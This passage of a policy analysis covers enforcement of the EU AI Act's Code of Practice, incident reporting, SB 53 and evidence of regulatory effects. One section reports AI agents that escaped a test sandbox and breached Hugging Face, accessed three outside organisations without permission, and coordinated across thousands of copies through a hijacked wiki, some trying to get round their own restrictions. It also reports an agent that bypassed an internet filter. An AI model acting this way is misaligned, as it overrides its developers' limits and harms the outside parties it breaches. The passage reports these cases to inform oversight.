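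In October she added a more pointed security question, asking whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

The AI Office sent the other set of requests to companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both put this group at more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Together these roughly match the total of more than 30 that the Commission confirmed on 1 September, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The figure of more than 30 therefore probably covers both sets, with about 20 companies receiving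 the copyright requests.

When the Commission requests information from a developer, it is not accusing the developer of breaking the rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent no requests to some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. A company that received no request may have satisfied the AI Office, or may still have been in informal talks with it.

In August, Virkkunen did not name the companies that had received information requests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral AI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. On 9 October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the Commission had not named any company before. The other names are not public.

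In the same round of interviews, Virkkunen suggested that companies' warnings about the dangers of AI might be partly marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is stricter than the Code, which allows a company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI did this a month earlier, when it classed Astra as Critical for cyber offence and released it with extra protections. If the AI Office adopted Virkkunen's view, developers would have a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed their highest threshold.

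### What the requests can compel

The AI Office can require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Accounts differ on when the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request. Mondaq lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Euractiv reports that the Commission can fine the company only if it also fails to answer a second request. Mätzler gives the title of the letters as "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account better. Where the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies have no duty to reply to a simple request but can be fined for a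 misleading reply. If the same rule applies to models, developers faced a greater immediate risk from answering falsely than from not answering.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can turn to its stronger powers, starting with its own evaluation of the model.

No company has published its reply. The best evidence of how the AI Office judges what companies send it is Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin says her own outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. It is consistent with TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*, which reports that Commission officials promised on 31 July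 to check whether they needed to take more formal steps.

Euronews called this an investigation, which may mean only that the AI Office is gathering information. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal compliance proceedings. As far as press reports up to early December 2026 show, the Commission had not fined any developer, found any in breach or ordered an evaluation of a model. These reports are weaker evidence than an official statement would be, because the AI Office publicises only some of its measures against particular companies.

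The requests nevertheless changed the AI Office's relationship with developers. Mätzler says the office took a very cooperative approach before August but now expects developers to have worked out whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documents, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or complied in some other way. Mätzler's firm sells representation services to these companies, which gives it an interest in stressing the demands, but it has also seen the letters sent to developers.

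### How the AI Office is filling in the Code

Much of the Code is open to interpretation, and the AI Office has been clarifying it through guidance. It published a reporting template for serious incidents on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). It also held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

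The AI Office enclosed guidance on how companies should carry out external evaluation with its safety requests. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models are now so hard to assess that evaluators need great expertise and enough time. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, which OpenAI released after the guidance went out. OpenAI had probably arranged that test before it saw the guidance, so its next system card will be better evidence of whether the guidance changed its practice.

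The most detailed guidance covers who inside a company must take responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the Code's eighth commitment. The commitment requires companies to allocate responsibilities for systemic risk, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The study focuses on allocating responsibilities, the part it finds most in need of clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist. Its legal interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding law and then the purpose of the rule. It also draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries.

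The Code calls the four responsibilities risk oversight (the board committee in its example), risk ownership (the executives who run research or products), support and monitoring (the executive who monitors them) and assurance (the audit function).

The public frameworks cover these four roles unevenly. OpenAI is clearest about oversight, which it assigns to the directors of its Irish company and a safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation. Ownership is also fairly clear, since OpenAI's leadership decides on releases. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommended the release of Astra, seems to provide support and monitoring, but it would fit that role only if its members were independent enough of the teams they review. OpenAI's framework does not make clear which body provides assurance.

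Google DeepMind's framework names no officer or committee, so it cannot be matched with any of the four roles. Under Anthropic's old policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made decisions and then informed the board. That covers ownership and some oversight, but if the officer both helps decide on a release and monitors the risk, the company has merged two roles that the Code separates.

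These gaps may exist only in the published versions, since the AI Office receives the full frameworks. The study is a non-binding interpretation, but a company that departs from the checklist now knows what the regulator is likely to ask. Outsiders can see whether a framework names an audit function, but not whether that function has enough staff and access to do its job.

### Agents that reached outside systems

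The requests went out in the summer of 2026, around the time of several safety incidents. Between April and July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed computer systems without permission. Four cases became public.

| Target | When | Developer | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |
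| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic on 30 July |
| DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers | 11 May to 2 July | OpenAI | Outside researchers, by early September |
| RubyGems, an online store of software packages | May | OpenAI | Outside researchers, 11 September |

The most serious incident was the Hugging Face attack. During an internal test of cyber abilities, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced that an AI agent system was responsible, without knowing whose model it was. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out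 how the test would score them.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, stresses that many copies of the models worked together and shared attack methods, so a safeguard designed to detect one misbehaving agent could miss the wider pattern. He is also sceptical about monitoring models' written reasoning. He argues that researchers may be able to spot trouble in a single transcript, but that this falls far short of raising an alarm in time across millions of them.

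Anthropic's case also arose in cybersecurity tests, when its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a dormant German wiki to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Four researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Some agents also tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

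Researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw at RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

Outsiders uncovered two of OpenAI's three cases months after they happened. A developer's published list of incidents is therefore a minimum, and companies that have reported none may still have had some.

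### What the companies changed afterwards

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in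 which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

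The halt to outside evaluations reduces oversight, and it came in the same month that the AI Office was asking developers how much access outside evaluators get. Anthropic had good reason to stop similar cyber tests until it could contain them, since its own agents had broken into other companies during such tests. But a long halt would leave Anthropic as the only judge of its models' cyber abilities, and the Code's exceptions to external evaluation do not include unsafe testing.

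In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for leading AI companies to embed evaluators from independent organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Euractiv reported that the heads of several laboratories had agreed over a weekend that month to strengthen their safety efforts, and that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about "planned changes" in how they align and control their models.

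Embedded evaluators could see much more than visiting testers, including models still in training. It is less clear whether they would meet the Code's standard of independence, because they would depend on someone for pay and office space. A pledge is also weaker evidence of changed safety practice than a pause. The pledge can be judged by whether the companies name the evaluators, disclose what they can see and let them publish their findings.

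### Were the incidents reported to the AI Office?

Under the Code, a serious incident report must include a timeline, the harm done, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. None of these reports is public, so the public record consists of what Commission officials have chosen to confirm.

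| Incident | What officials or the press have confirmed |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it |
| Three organisations | Anthropic told the Commission before going public; no formal report is on public record |
| German wiki | Most outlets say that OpenAI filed a report; Euractiv says it did not |
| RubyGems | No formal report by 18 September |

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission promptly about the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July it identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and it informed the Commission before its public statement the next day, well within the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It is not publicly known whether that first notice was the formal report or whether OpenAI used the Commission's template.

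Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* connects the report to the wiki. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, but in the words ABC Color quotes he did not specify which incident the report covered, and OpenAI had already filed one about Hugging Face. It is more likely than not that OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI had delayed.

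OpenAI may not have been required to report the wiki incident. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds the case hard to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident. It involved no deaths and no disruption of critical infrastructure, and filling an abandoned website with messages is hard to count as serious harm to property. Hennis, who runs a compliance training firm, thinks the Code makes it easier to report doubtful cases because, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

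Hennis also points to the Code's rules on near misses, a term that does not appear in the Act. A signatory must reassess its framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks may no longer be acceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report. A signatory that decided the wiki and RubyGems cases were not serious enough to report would still have to consider them in its own risk assessment, but the public would learn of this only if the company published a revised framework.

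Euractiv draws the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's attitude, that the company may be reading the duty narrowly because it reported only Hugging Face, the gravest case. That inference depends on the disputed question of whether OpenAI also reported the wiki incident. If it did, the only known unreported case is RubyGems, where OpenAI says it could not confirm any attack. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed further cases of models acting in unexpected ways and announced a new internal framework to speed up reporting. This change in procedure followed an explicit warning from the Commission that companies should take incident reports seriously.

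Commentators disagree on whether the duty to report covers tests at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the rules do apply, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and OpenAI therefore had duties for it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

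The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger in this case because the exemption covers models not yet on the market. That argument does not apply to an unreleased model. Companies now train and test their most capable agents for weeks or months before release, and an agent that escaped in that period could do the same damage to another company. On Küsters' reading, its developer would have no legal duty to tell the AI Office.

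## Whether the EU rules caused the changes

A change counts as an effect of the EU rules only if it would not have happened without them, but nobody can observe what developers would have done otherwise. Companies also rarely explain why they changed something, and several causes usually act at once. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), discussing the influence of their own index in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, called it "notoriously difficult" to explain why corporate behaviour changes.

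Researchers can only estimate what developers would have done without the rules by using a substitute, such as companies that the rules affect less, or the same company before a legal date or in another country. Before making these comparisons, it helps to know what else was pushing developers toward the same changes.

### What California requires and what only the Code requires

California's SB 53 is the most important rival explanation because it covers much of the same ground as the Code's safety chapter. The bill was introduced in January 2025, signed on 29 September, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers therefore spent the second half of 2025 preparing for both sets of rules.

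AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text of California's SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

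| Subject | The Code's safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published, with limited redactions |
| Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Thresholds in a form the company chooses |
| Independent external evaluation | The default, with two exceptions | The company describes its approach and how far it used outsiders |
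| Report on a new model | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Public summary of risk assessments and results, which can be part of a system card |
| Risk from the company's own use of a model | No separate regular report | Summary to a state office, normally every three months |
| Protection of model weights | Against attackers of a stated skill and budget | The company describes its practices |
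| Changes to the framework | Changelog, and new version to the AI Office | New version and reasons published within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Fines from the Commission since August 2026 | Civil penalty |

California's attorney general enforces the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

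The EU and California rules differ most in what companies must make public, so a public framework dated 2026 is better evidence of California's influence than of the EU's. The EU's Code has stricter requirements for how companies test models and what they must prove to a regulator, but the results go to the AI Office, so public documents probably understate the EU's influence.

Several requirements in the Code have no equivalent in SB 53:

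- assessing harmful manipulation and setting a tier for it;
- assessing how much a model helps human attackers with cyber offence, since SB 53 counts only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight;
- forecasting when the company will have a model beyond its highest tier so far;
- using independent external evaluation unless an exception applies;
- meeting standards for the testing itself, such as drawing out a model's full ability;
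- adding a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable;
- assigning named kinds of responsibility for risk, where California requires only "internal governance practices".

The Code also covers more kinds of incident than California's law, which mostly limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition, so California's law is unlikely to explain why OpenAI reported it to the Commission.

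Where the EU rules and California's SB 53 overlap, asking which one caused a change can be misleading. Suppose both require a framework and a company publishes one. Without the EU rules, the company would still have to publish it under SB 53, and without SB 53, it would still have to give a framework to the AI Office. Each law would then seem to have little effect, although together they might have a large one.

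New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's governor called SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country, so the later laws cannot explain what developers published in the summer of 2025. They matter more for what developers do next, because a company that must satisfy several states has more reason to keep its framework even if one law changes.

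### Causes that have nothing to do with legislation

Developers added most of the new safeguards against misuse because their models became more capable. In OpenAI's September 2026 releases, for example, the protections varied with each model's capability even though the law was the same.

Customers also matter, especially for documentation. Wan and colleagues found that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing. IBM advertises its openness with the slogan "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust".

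Competitors also copy each other. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the index's 100 indicators. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked between fourth and eighth among the 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. A company that follows its competitors might adopt a practice that started with the EU rules even if it never considered those rules.

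Outside scrutiny can also lead companies to disclose information that no law requires them to publish. While preparing reports for the 2024 index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card for its main model.

Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers could compare companies under scrutiny with others. In 2017, researchers found that face recognition systems from three companies worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later, the three companies had reduced these gaps considerably, while two systems that had not been in the first test had gaps similar to those the three had started with. The comparison suggests that publicity caused the improvement, because the other two systems show roughly what might have happened without it.

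### A difference-in-differences example

Researchers can make a similar comparison with the Code by using a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group over a period and subtracts the change in another group that the policy did not affect. The second group's change serves as an estimate of how the first group would have changed without the policy. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

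Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Transparency Index. All but AI21 Labs and Meta later signed the whole Code. Most of the scores below come from Wan and colleagues or from subtracting the changes they list. The 2024 score for AI21 Labs comes from the company itself.

| Company | Signed the Code? | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | −2 |
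| Anthropic | Yes | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | No | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Meta | No | 60 | 31 | −29 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The signatories' changes add up to −17. Divided by seven companies, this is an average change of −2.4 points.
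2. The non-signatories' changes add up to −38. Divided by two, this is an average change of −19.0 points.
3. The difference is −2.4 − (−19.0) = 16.6 points.

Signing the Code can't have kept companies 16.6 points more open than they would otherwise have been, as the result implies, because the 2025 scores are for models that companies released before the final Code existed. The method must be measuring something other than the effect of signing.

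The groups' scores were not moving in parallel before that either. Six of the nine companies also have scores for 2023. From 2023 to 2024, the four future signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) gained 13 points on average, while AI21 Labs and Meta gained 28. The same calculation for that year gives −15, which would mean that future signatories were falling behind. Over both years, the difference is only about −3. AI21 Labs and Meta also started from higher scores in 2024, averaging 67.5 against 51.9 for the signatories, so their scores had more room to drop.

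The result also depends on one or two companies. Without IBM and Meta, the difference shrinks from 16.6 points to 1. A gap of 16.6 points could easily be due to chance. There are 36 ways to pick two of the nine companies as the comparison group, regardless of who signed, and eight of them, including the real one, give a difference at least that large.

Only nine of the index's 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They raised the standard for several, so part of every company's drop in score comes from stricter criteria. They also aligned some indicators on training data with the AI Office's template. A company preparing its EU paperwork early would have had those answers ready, whether or not it had become more open in general. Wan and colleagues also report that the 2023 index informed the Act's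 transparency requirements. The index is therefore not an entirely independent measure of the law's effects.

The way companies took part in the index also changed. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, 74% of the companies it approached agreed to write their own reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. All nine companies in the table wrote their own in 2024. In 2025 the researchers wrote the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral AI, both signatories, which probably lowered their scores. IBM's gain may partly reflect careful form-filling, because almost all its answers followed the format of the researchers' examples.

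Even a perfect index would not remove the self-selection already described. The Act also binds companies that did not sign the Code, so comparing signatories with non-signatories could show at most the effect of signing, not of the law itself. Most developers release one model with one set of documents worldwide, so competitors and customers everywhere see changes made for the EU. If Meta copied a practice that Google had adopted because of the Code, the gap between them would close, and the Code would seem to have had less effect.

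Wan and colleagues expect the duty to publish training data summaries to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. If the indicators stay the same, that edition would solve the problems of timing and measurement, but it would still cover only a few companies.

### Tracing the Code's requirements in company documents

Company documents can provide evidence even without comparing groups of companies. If a requirement exists only in the Code and then appears in a company's documents, the Code is the most likely source. This inference is stronger when the requirement is unusual. Annual reviews, for example, are weak evidence because they are in both the Code and SB 53, and many companies already had them.

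OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is useful for this test because it covers both the EU and Californian laws and borrows wording from each. It defines loss of control partly as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the Code's wording. The same sentence includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a list that comes from California's SB 53. The framework also covers some internal use of models that might evade oversight, which is a Californian requirement. Its coverage of harmful manipulation and its six-monthly decision on whether to update Model Reports can only come from the Code.

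This test shows which law influenced the text, but not whether anyone at the company works differently. OpenAI could adopt the Code's definition of cyber offence without changing any of its cyber tests. The evidence of a change in practice is stronger for Google because the company also ran a study of manipulation with human participants.

The documents also omit some requirements, such as the forecast, which neither Google nor OpenAI publishes. At least in public, the companies have adopted the Code unevenly.

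### Changes around the legal dates

Changes caused by a law should often come shortly before or after it starts to apply. The relevant dates are 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began; 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect; and 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The more closely a change follows one of these dates, the less likely it is to have another cause, as long as nothing else happened at the same time.

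Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the California law prompted it. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold seven weeks after the EU duties began. This suggests that the EU rules prompted the change, because California's law does not cover that risk. OpenAI published its framework in late May 2026, which is not close to any of the three dates.

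Training data summaries are the best evidence that enforcement had an effect. Most large developers published their first ones between the spring of 2026 and the first days of enforcement, although California's law on training data had applied since January. But researchers counted the summaries only a few times in that period, so it is not clear how many companies acted just before the deadline and how many had been working towards it since the spring.

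This test works badly for security and incident reporting in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in the last two weeks of July, so their changes in August could be a reaction to the incidents, the new powers or both. The test can also miss real effects. A company that prepares a year early will show no jump, and one that holds a new document until its next model release will seem to be responding to the release.

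### What companies do only in the EU

If a company does something only in the EU, the reason is probably specific to the EU. OpenAI's Irish directors oversee systemic risk in the EU, a role that would make little sense without EU law. Incident reports to the AI Office are another example.

When developers change their practice because of Europe, they are not always responding to EU law. OpenAI's cybersecurity plan for Europe, for example, may owe more to its wish for good relations with European governments than to the law.

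The larger limitation is that developers' safety practice differs little between regions. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, and a developer usually writes one system card for all its customers. Companies that sell worldwide also often apply the strictest market's rules everywhere because it is simpler, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. If Google ran a manipulation test for the Code, the test would appear in documents that Americans read too, so finding the same practice everywhere does not mean that the EU had no influence. The Transparency Index has an indicator for whether companies disclose regional differences in their usage policies, which could help, but those policies cover what users may do with a model, not how the developer tests it.

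The most direct method is to ask the people involved. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study of another index, one that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read internal documents from the organisation behind the index, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. A similar study of the Code would need to reach the employees who wrote the frameworks and ran the tests. They may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the law's role, but researchers would learn more by comparing their accounts with internal drafts than by reading published documents alone.

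### Four questions about eleven changes

The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of whether the EU rules caused each change. The judgement is based on whether the company, or others like it, had already made the change before August 2025, whether another law requires it, whether developers that had not signed the Code made it too, and what reason the company gave.

| Change | Before August 2025? | Required by another law? | Done by non-signatories? | Company's reason | Likeliest main cause |
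|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish training data summaries, 2026 | No | Partly, by California's law on training data | Yes, but the duty covers them too | Google and OpenAI said in January that they were working on the requirements | The Act, helped by enforcement |
| OpenAI reports the Hugging Face attack to the Commission, July 2026 | No | Doubtful under SB 53 | Not known | None on record | The Act and the Code |
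| OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee systemic risk, May 2026 | No | Only general internal governance | Not known | To meet legal duties | The Code |
| OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its framework, May 2026 | Yes, as persuasion, until April 2025 | No | Nvidia covered persuasion by March 2025 | To meet legal duties, including the Code | The Code |
| Google adds a manipulation threshold and a study, autumn 2025 | Research only | No | Nvidia's framework covered persuasion | Builds on its own research | The Code, with earlier research |
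| Google raises its recommended security level, April 2026 | At a lower level | SB 53 sets no level | Not known | Cites British guidance, METR and other companies | Unclear; the Code is plausible |
| xAI publishes a card for Grok 4 and a new framework, August 2025 | A draft framework only | Not until January 2026 | Yes, Meta had a framework | It had promised a new framework | Signing the Code, public criticism or both |
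| Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Mostly, in its voluntary policy | Yes, SB 53 | Yes, Meta had a framework | SB 53 and other rules | SB 53 |
| OpenAI publishes results from five named evaluators, September 2026 | Partly | SB 53 requires a summary of their involvement | AI21 Labs named its evaluators in 2025 | None linked to the EU | Existing practice |
| Developers strengthen safeguards against misuse, 2025–26 | Yes, from May 2025 | No specific safeguard | Meta's framework calls for them | Their own thresholds | More capable models |
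| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, summer and autumn 2026 | Not known | No | Not known | Their agents' unauthorised actions | Safety incidents |

The changes that the EU rules likely caused are mostly documents, reports and formal responsibilities. Google's manipulation study is the only new test among them, though Google's earlier research helps to explain why the company was ready so soon. Factors other than the EU rules better explain the stronger safeguards and the pauses, which affect risk more directly.

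No row has a clear answer on all four questions. The training data summaries come closest, but non-signatories published them too because the duty applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. This shows that signing the Code was not necessary for the change, but it isn't evidence for or against an effect of the law.

The questions can also mislead, because a practice that began before August 2025 may have been early preparation for the Act, and companies' explanations can be self-serving. For example, a company might blame a regulator for a change its customers dislike.

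The table would also omit any longer test or security fix that the AI Office obtained in private, so the actual mix of paperwork and safeguards might be quite different.

### Three views of what the law adds

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says it is too early to tell. This was clearly right when the report came out in February 2026. SB 53 had been in force for about a month, the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and researchers had found hardly any training data summaries. Ten months later, this caution still makes sense for testing and safeguards, because most of the evidence is in confidential files. It is excessive for the training data summaries, because the Act's influence on them is fairly clear.

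Developers often argue that the new laws mainly codify what they were already doing, as OpenAI did when it signed the Code. Anthropic made the same argument about its compliance framework and added that other laboratories had voluntarily adopted similar approaches. California's legislature partly agreed, finding in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice".

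The record before August 2025 supports this view for frameworks, system cards and safeguards at the leading companies. It doesn't explain the training data summaries, which the large developers had not been publishing, or OpenAI's decision to bring back a risk it had dropped a year earlier. It also provides little evidence about companies that were behind. In the same SB 53 finding, the legislature noted that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and gave this as a reason for making reporting mandatory. A law could therefore change little at Anthropic but still affect companies that publish late or not at all.

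Others think the main value of a law is to stop companies from abandoning good practices. Anthropic argued this about SB 53 when it published its compliance framework, so a developer can hold this view and also think the law codifies existing practice. If a rule sets a minimum that the leading companies already meet, it will seem to have no effect until one of them wants to do less.

There is good evidence that companies withdraw information when no law stops them. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in the 2024 index but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, but disclosed nothing on the subject a year later. Wan and colleagues compared answers on the same subjects in both years, so the harder scoring in 2025 does not explain these changes. The Act may not prevent further withdrawals, because companies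 need not publish most of the technical documentation it requires.

It is harder to show that a law has stopped a company from weakening its safety commitments. The closest case is nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy but kept in its compliance framework. Both SB 53 and the Code require Anthropic to address these risks, so it is impossible to tell which one led Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic might also have kept them without either, since the company itself chose to split its commitments between two documents.

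Anthropic also worded its claim carefully, saying that the law stops developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the Code, the AI Office sees each new version, but the company still proposes its own limit for acceptable risk. Both arrangements make weakening a commitment more visible and therefore riskier for the company, but neither sets a fixed minimum level of safety.

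A clear test would come if a company openly wanted to lower its safeguards while the Code applied to it. This could happen if OpenAI used its clause on competitors' safeguards. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to object, and if it did, OpenAI would have to decide whether to back down.
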